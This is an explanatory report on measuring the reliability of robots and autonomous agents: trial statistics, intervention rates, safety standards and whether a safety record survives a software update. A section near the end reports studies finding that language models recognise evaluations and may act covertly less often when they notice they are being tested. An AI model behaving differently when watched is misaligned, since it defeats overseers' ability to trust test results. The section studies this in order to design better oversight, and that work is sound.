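In 9.3% of attempts, the robot failed to insert the item but kept hold of it, so it could try again later. Another 4.8% of attempts ended in a defect. The robot dropped something on the floor in 3.8% of attempts and damaged something in 0.2%, and the remaining defects were problems such as an item hanging out of the bin. The robot stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At that speed, it would drop an item about every six minutes and damage one about every hour and a half. A fair comparison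 with people would also need the number of items they drop and damage.

These figures are precise enough to help decide the conditions in which the robot should work. Its attempts ended in a defect 3.6% of the time when it placed an item in free space or on top of another, and 9.7% of the time when it first had to sweep other items aside. Amazon could therefore reduce defects by leaving the crowded bins to people, though the robot would then do less of the work.

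Failures do little harm, so Amazon can also experiment during ordinary operation. To learn what would happen, the system took extra risks in up to 5% of attempts while collecting data to train its models. It also carried on when the elastic bands across a bin had not opened fully, because 60% of those attempts still succeeded. Hudson and colleagues say this must change as the system expands. A company could not reasonably collect failures this way with a robot that lifts people.

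### Chores in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested its robots on tidying toys, making beds and folding towels in 30 homes in the San Francisco area. The robots had practised these chores elsewhere but had no training in these homes. They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report. A policy trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9%.

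华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, another Chinese report, says that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys and got no credit for finishing part of a task. A robot that handles each toy correctly 96% of the time would clear 14 toys in about 56% of attempts. A robot can therefore score low on a long task even if it performs each step fairly reliably.

The margin of error on the 56% would be about five percentage points either way if the attempts were independent. It is probably wider, because each home had about 14 attempts with the same furniture and lighting. For a company deciding whether to sell the robot, the number of homes (30) matters more than the number of attempts (420).

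A crooked duvet and a safety intervention also lower the success rate by the same amount. A household could tolerate many crooked duvets, so Figure would need to count safety interventions separately to show how much supervision the robot needs.

The company 1X plans to let owners of its NEO home robot schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This is a sensible form of supervised trial, but 1X would have to record which tasks the expert helped with before anyone could judge how the robot performs alone.

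### Minutes or hours between interventions

Most robotics experiments test one attempt at a time and let a person tidy up in between. Tommoro instead ran a humanoid robot continuously for an hour, so a badly placed object stayed where it was for the next attempt. The robot completed 124 tasks an hour and needed help about 26 times. The comparison policy, the widely used π0.5, completed 19 tasks and needed help about 78 times. Tommoro had found in earlier experiments that policies with high success rates on single attempts could deteriorate rapidly when repeating the task.

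Other robots have run for longer. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, says a later policy made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. and assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory. Even if nobody helped during the 18 hours of coffee making, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one intervention every six hours. A company can also choose to publish only its best day, which makes the true rate harder to infer.

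Physical Intelligence also tested a policy on a laundry robot at a dry cleaner's, where it ran autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). In a ten-hour day, the other 8% would be 48 minutes of human help. A supervisor could look after several robots much more easily if those minutes went to one long jam than if they were spread over about a hundred half-minute corrections.

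Companies also define interventions differently. Tommoro counts one whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it. *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a study of industrial robots, counts collisions, repeated motion without progress, and scenes so disordered that the robot can't recover. A slow robot that would eventually succeed could therefore count as needing an intervention under Tommoro's definition but not under the one in *Cortex 2.0*. Companies' definitions also varied in California's disengagement reports.

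Interventions can become less frequent as robots learn from them. In *ARMADA* (2025), several robots share human operators, and the policy trains on the operators' interventions. After two rounds of training, the intervention rate fell by 23 percentage points. The rate had started higher than a rival method's, partly because the system returned to an earlier point in the task when it detected a failure.

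### What 20 successes in 20 attempts show

Robotics researchers often judge a policy on 20 to 30 attempts with a real robot, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, the lowest true success rate p that n successes in n attempts leave plausible at 95% confidence is:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 attempts this gives 86%.

| Attempts | Lowest plausible success rate, no failures | Lowest plausible success rate, one failure |
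|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 50 | 94% | 91% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |
| 300 | 99% | 98% |

With its success rate of 85.9%, Amazon's warehouse robot would have about a one in 21 chance of succeeding in all 20 of 20 attempts. It would have a 95% chance of damaging nothing in those attempts, so a test that short would almost certainly miss the failure that Hudson and colleagues consider most costly.

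### Comparing policies with few attempts

Developers often need to know only whether a new policy is better than the old one. They may run 20 attempts with each, look at the scores, and run more if the result is unclear. This makes them more likely to get the answer they want by chance, as does extending a road test after a death.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that lets evaluators check the results after each attempt. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of attempts and an acceptable chance of a false result, such as 5%. The method spreads that chance over all the planned attempts and calculates which scores would justify stopping after each one. The test ends early if the difference between the policies is obvious, but may remain undecided if it is small.

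In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 attempts. The new test needed 19 to 23 attempts with each version to find the difference, depending on the maximum number of attempts chosen. In another experiment, two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 attempts, and the test did not establish which was better. A test would need about 490 attempts with each policy, by the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

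Comparing many policies creates more chances for error. Ten policies make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, 45 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 90% chance of finding at least one false difference. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) divides the 5% among all the pairs, so each comparison needs much stronger evidence. Badithela and colleagues also divide it, but once a pair is settled, they reassign its share to the remaining pairs. They also concentrate attempts where a decision seems closest, and report needing up to 50% fewer attempts than other rigorous methods.

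*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gets more information from each attempt by scoring partial progress. This helps researchers choose between two policies that both usually fail. But none of these methods shows whether the better policy is good enough to work alone. The towel policy that scored 92% still failed about once in 12 attempts.

### Do laboratory results carry over?

A robot's laboratory score may not predict how well it performs after small changes to the scene. Snyder and colleagues tested one policy on wiping up a spill. It succeeded in 80% of attempts with the kind of white towel and short blue mug used in its training, but in only 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug.

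A simulation may rank two policies correctly without predicting how often either will need help. Tommoro's policy ran 1.3 times as long as π0.5 between interventions in simulation and three times as long on a real robot. The simulated and real tasks differed, so the simulator may not account for the whole discrepancy. Badithela and colleagues use simulated results only to plan which real attempts to make first, so a misleading simulation wastes some attempts but doesn't make a false ranking more likely.

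BMW says the move from laboratory to factory went faster than expected. Siemens had a harder time at its factory in Erlangen, Germany, according to *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026). Two robot arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid would close. After preparing in a mock-up, the engineers had about two weeks in the factory.

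The researchers began with fewer bags, arranged so that the robots could grasp them easily, and removed these restrictions over three rounds. The policy had to succeed in at least 70% of attempts before moving to the next round. This threshold is clear, but a policy whose true success rate is below 70% can pass a short test by chance. In a test of 20 attempts, a policy with a true success rate of 60% would have a one in four chance of scoring at least 70%.

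The final success rates "did not meet expectations". In 65% of the failures in the last two runs, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up more than one bag. Many failures happened because the cameras had a poor view. More hours of the same trial would not have fixed the view, but the trial was long enough for the engineers to learn that they needed another one.

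### Safety standards for robots

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, deals with this unreliability by requiring measures that protect people whatever the robot's task software does. The 2025 revision requires a risk assessment and protective measures such as guards, emergency stops and limits on speed or force near people. Safety functions must meet set levels of reliability. The standard doesn't set a minimum success rate or number of trial hours for a learned policy.

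This approach works as long as the protective functions, like the safety layers described earlier, don't depend on the policy. Where they do, the European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an outside body to assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can change by itself.

Cutting the power makes most robot arms stop, but a walking humanoid has to keep balancing, so it will fall, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. ISO's separate standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, was still a draft in 2025. Until it is finished, the simplest protection is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall. BMW's barriers did roughly that, but it isn't an option in a home.

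### Language models that plan for robots

Some physical systems now take instructions from general-purpose language models. In an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025, two teams of four employees without robotics experience programmed robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Anthropic's model Claude completed seven of eight tasks and worked faster than the other team, which completed six.

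People decided which code to run, but that did not prevent every mistake. The Claude team told its robot to move forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. Checking the distance to the nearest obstacle would have been a more dependable safeguard than relying on an organiser to react quickly.

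NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used much stricter checks when Claude planned two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars in December 2025. Claude studied images from orbit and chose a series of points for the rover to drive through. Engineers reviewed the route and made small changes, partly because pictures from the ground showed sand ripples that Claude had not seen. They also ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover then drove about 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

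Both Mars drives that Claude planned succeeded, but a success rate as low as 22% is still plausible after only two attempts, so the drives are weak evidence of how reliably it plans. The engineers could accept the plans because they had time to check each one before sending it. Nobody can take over during a drive, because signals take minutes to reach Mars. Checking each plan in advance would not suit a robot that must react within a second.

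### Agents that can tell they are being tested

All the statistics in this section assume that an agent behaves the same way during a test as it does afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because its engineers had written software that recognised emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. American regulators exposed this in 2015. A language model might learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them without anyone programming it to do so.

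Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the first as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models were better at recognising tests when an AI agent was carrying out a task than in ordinary chat.

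Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that it can in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from users, and such actions became much rarer. But the models also mentioned being tested more often in their written reasoning, and they were less likely to act covertly when they mentioned it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

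These experiments used text and simulated tools, so they don't show that a robot would behave worse after probation. A controller that sees only temperatures and valve positions is much less likely to work out that somebody is watching. The concern is greater for an agent that reads its instructions, file names and messages from its supervisors, any of which could reveal that it is in a trial.

Making probation and ordinary service look alike to the agent would help more with this problem than a longer probation. Extra time would not solve it, because an agent that recognises its supervisors at the start can still recognise them months later. A company could keep the same logs and monitoring after promotion, remove human supervisors from randomly chosen shifts without telling the agent, and compare its behaviour with and without them. The safety layer would have to stay on during those shifts.

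## Whether a safety record survives an update

Even a trial that closely matches ordinary service provides evidence only about the version of the agent that was tested. After promotion, companies keep updating their agents and using them in new places and seasons. With each change, somebody has to decide how much of the old record still counts.

The simplest policies are to keep the whole record or to discard it. A company that keeps everything treats the new version as if it had done the old version's driving. It gives a hundred million clean miles the same weight after a complete retraining as after a change to the passengers' screen. Discarding everything avoids that mistake but wastes good evidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely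 do. A fleet that needs 275 million miles without a death, and restarts the count with every release, may never reach that total.

Restarting the count after an update can also be the less cautious choice. Suppose the target is one failure in 1,000 runs, a controller fails on its 500th run, and engineers fix the fault. If they restart the count, they need about 3,000 runs without a failure. If they keep the 500 runs and the failure, and assume the fix achieved nothing, they need 4,740 runs in total under the ordinary bound, or 4,240 more. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright in favour of keeping the failure in the record. But under the ordinary bound, keeping it is stricter than restarting only if the failure comes within about the first 1,740 runs.

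### From winter to summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a University of Warwick paper from August 2026, explores an approach between the two policies. In its example, a self-driving car has operated in a city all winter without a failure, and an assessor must decide whether it is safe enough for summer. The software and the roads stay the same, but adverse scenarios, such as driving in rain or poor visibility, fall from 14% of all scenarios in winter to 9% in summer.

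Let X_A be the probability that the car fails in a random winter scenario, and X_B the same probability for summer. The assessor starts with these beliefs:

- Pr(X_A ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X_B ≤ ε) = θ. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident (θ) that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000 (ε).
- Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ. The assessor is 90% confident (φ) that summer is no worse than winter.

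The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Conservative Bayesian Inference then uses the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs, as it does for an unchanged system.

In the paper's example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The worst case that Salako and colleagues had derived for the same constraints helps to explain why. It divides the assessor's belief among four possibilities:

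| Possibility | Starting probability | Effect of a clean winter record |
|---|---|---|
| The car fails once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons | 70% | Slightly less likely with each success |
| It fails slightly more than once in 1,000 in both seasons | 10% | Much less likely after a few thousand successes |
| It never fails in winter but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 in summer | 10% | More likely |
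| It always fails in winter but is safe in summer | 10% | Impossible after one success |

Winter evidence helps by making the second possibility less likely. Once that possibility is very unlikely, the main remaining danger is that the car is perfect in winter but unsafe in summer. No amount of winter driving is evidence against that, so the assessor needs summer driving.

A very long winter record can even lower confidence. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, Salako and colleagues' formula gives these results:

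| Failure-free winter scenarios | Confidence in the summer claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 85% |
| 2,200 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 76% |
| 50,000 | 5% |

The Warwick paper instead reports that confidence rises from 84.4% with no winter scenarios to 89.9% with 1,000, then levels off. The 89.9% seems to be an error, because the four possibilities above satisfy all the paper's constraints but give only 85%. The exchange rate between winter and summer scenarios is more reliable, since the formula makes 1,000 winter scenarios worth about 160 summer ones.

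The fall in confidence follows from the assessor's stated beliefs, though it looks absurd. Being 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter doesn't determine how likely summer is to be worse if winter is exceptionally safe. Fifty thousand perfect winter scenarios suggest that winter is exceptionally safe, and the assessor hasn't ruled out that those are the cases in which summer is worse.

### When the software changes

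The Warwick paper holds the car fixed, but the same mathematics can compare an old version of the software with a new one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* supposes that an old version has already driven, without a death, the 69 million miles it needed to support the claim that it matches human drivers. How far the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

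- At 100% confidence, it needs no further miles.
- At 99%, it needs 19 million, or about five weeks of driving at the pace of Waymo's fleet in spring 2026.
- At 80%, it needs 170 million, or about ten months.

The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor had separate reasons to think the old version met its engineering goal, but has only the comparison as evidence for the new version.

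The reason for expecting an improvement also matters. Suppose a plant replaces its controller with one built by a more careful method. Such controllers are usually better, but if the old one has an excellent record, it may have been an unusually good product of the older method, and the replacement may well be worse. If the plant instead keeps the old controller and adds an independent monitor that can only shut the process down, the plant should become safer however good or bad the controller is. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) call this "unconditional improvement" in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*.

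Under this stronger condition, a longer clean record for the old version never lowers confidence in the new one. But confidence still has a ceiling. If the new version has made n runs without a failure, the ceiling is

φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

where φ is the confidence that the change did no harm, ε is the engineering goal and p is the failure rate in the claim. At n = 0 this is simply φ. So if the assessor is 90% sure that an update did no harm, even a billion clean runs of the old version can't justify more than 90% confidence in the untested new one. With the failure rates from the winter example, reaching 95% would take about 830 failure-free runs of the new version. An assessor who started at 80% with no old record would need about 1,730.

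An assessor could estimate φ from how often similar updates have reduced safety. To support a φ of 99% from that history alone, a company would need about 300 similar updates, none of which had reduced safety. If each of ten updates has an independent 1% chance of reducing safety, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. Unconditional improvement is especially hard to justify when a learned policy is retrained, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the reason for it.

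Reusing the old version's estimate isn't safe even if the new version is certain to be better, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. An assessor might take the range of failure rates considered plausible for the old system, apply it unchanged to the new one and then update it with test results. This seemingly cautious method can be too optimistic. A test would almost immediately expose an old system that fails once in ten demands, but an improved version that fails once in 10,000 could pass the same test and go into service. In one of their examples, after 100,000 failure-free tests, the method predicts a failure about once in 112,000 demands, while the worst case consistent with certainty that the new system is better is about once in 38,000.

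### How companies check an update

Companies first rerun stored tests to check whether the update has broken something that used to work, a practice called regression testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs a candidate release through simulated collision scenarios and compares the collisions and serious injuries with its acceptance criteria. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, found no universal threshold for release and recommends adding failures and new situations from road logs to the stored tests.

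These tests can take a long time even for simple functions. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) examines five updates to a car's adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, which could combine into 11 new configurations. The full set of 224 tests takes 59 hours of simulation, so running it on every configuration, one after another, would take 27 days. The study therefore looks for ways to run first the tests most likely to fail. That saves time, but stored tests can reveal problems only in situations that someone thought to include.

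In silent running, also called shadow deployment, the new version receives live data and produces commands while the old version stays in control. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested this method on updates to components of embodied agents, which act through a body such as a robot's. Isolated tests found 60% of the detected regressions, and silent running found the other 40%. These percentages leave out regressions that both methods missed. Faults in how a component retried a failed action appeared only during silent running, because they depended on live timing.

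A silent version's commands also never take effect. If the silent version would have braked too late, the old version still brakes on time, so engineers have to judge what would have happened from the difference between the two commands or from a simulation.

The next step is usually to release the update to a small part of the fleet. This is a form of confidence bootstrapping, for which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) give a mathematical basis in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. A small release, like a cap on fleet size, reveals rare faults slowly. A hundred cars each driving 150 miles a day would need 200 days to have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that appears once in a million miles.

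If something goes wrong, the company can return the cars to the old version, and this can happen automatically if the software can recognise the failure. Automatic return works well for a software crash or a burst of sudden braking, but badly when the agent confidently does the wrong thing, because nothing in its own data looks like a failure.

### The update that passed school buses

A Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a fault in how its cars responded to stopped school buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account. The software already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software could treat a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on while the bus's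 lights were still flashing.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known violation, found through Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the cause after noticing more violations |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
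| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but no collisions. Millions of clean miles on earlier software provided little evidence about an interaction that didn't exist before August. Running the new version in the background during school terms, without letting it control the car, might have exposed the fault early, since it would have proposed driving on when the old version kept the car stopped.

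Waymo finished installing the fix eight weeks after the first known violation. Its chronology doesn't mention returning the fleet to the earlier release in the meantime. On 24 November, a week after the installation ended, Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had implemented a fix.

The fix may not have been enough. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, which relies on press reports. It said that most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. This is good evidence that the problem continued, but it doesn't show that the fix achieved nothing, because the period after the fix is several times as long as the period before it.

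Tesla dealt with a more obvious fault much faster. On 23 October 2021 it sent an update to owners who were testing its driver-assistance software, and some cars began braking for no reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) attributes this to a communication failure between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode. Owners began reporting the problem the next morning, and within hours Tesla had cancelled the remaining installations and was returning cars to older software or switching off their emergency braking. It began installing a corrected version on 25 October. The recall covered 11,728 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes. The limited release and the quick return to older software worked because drivers could easily notice the fault, though cars with emergency braking switched off had less protection until it was restored.

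### Which changes need fresh evidence

Rules differ greatly in which changes they cover and what they require:

| Rule | Changes covered | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| California's driverless permits | Seven listed changes, none of them a software update | More test miles, and an updated safety case for deployment |
| US federal recall rule | Updates that fix a safety defect | A recall notice |
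| "Proven in use" under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems | Any change to the system or its conditions of use | New evidence, because the old record no longer qualifies |
| US simplified approval of medical devices, known as 510(k) | A new device | A demonstration that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market |
| French railway safety law | A change to the system | A demonstration that safety is at least equivalent |

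The federal recall rule, which InsideEVs quotes from NHTSA, applies to repairs. It required Waymo to report the November update that fixed the school-bus fault, but not the August update that introduced it.

Salako and colleagues describe the IEC 61508 condition as perhaps too "Draconian". It prevents a company from relying on an outdated record, but it treats a corrected typing error and a new learned policy alike. The medical and railway rules use the "no worse than before" argument, but Littlewood and colleagues note that none of the industries that use it seems to have defined it mathematically. A manufacturer that is 80% sure its product is no worse could therefore present much the same case as one that is 99% sure. In the 2020 driving example, the difference between those two levels of confidence was 151 million miles.

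Waymo's own process is closer to the proven-in-use approach in one respect. Each approval covers a specific configuration of the software, vehicle and operating envelope, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) recommends change impact analysis, in which engineers work out how an update affects the system's safety. This could limit retesting to the affected parts of the safety case. The analysis is harder for a single learned policy that turns camera images directly into driving, because retraining may affect everything the car does. Even at Waymo, a change to prediction altered how the cars behaved around school buses, through existing features.
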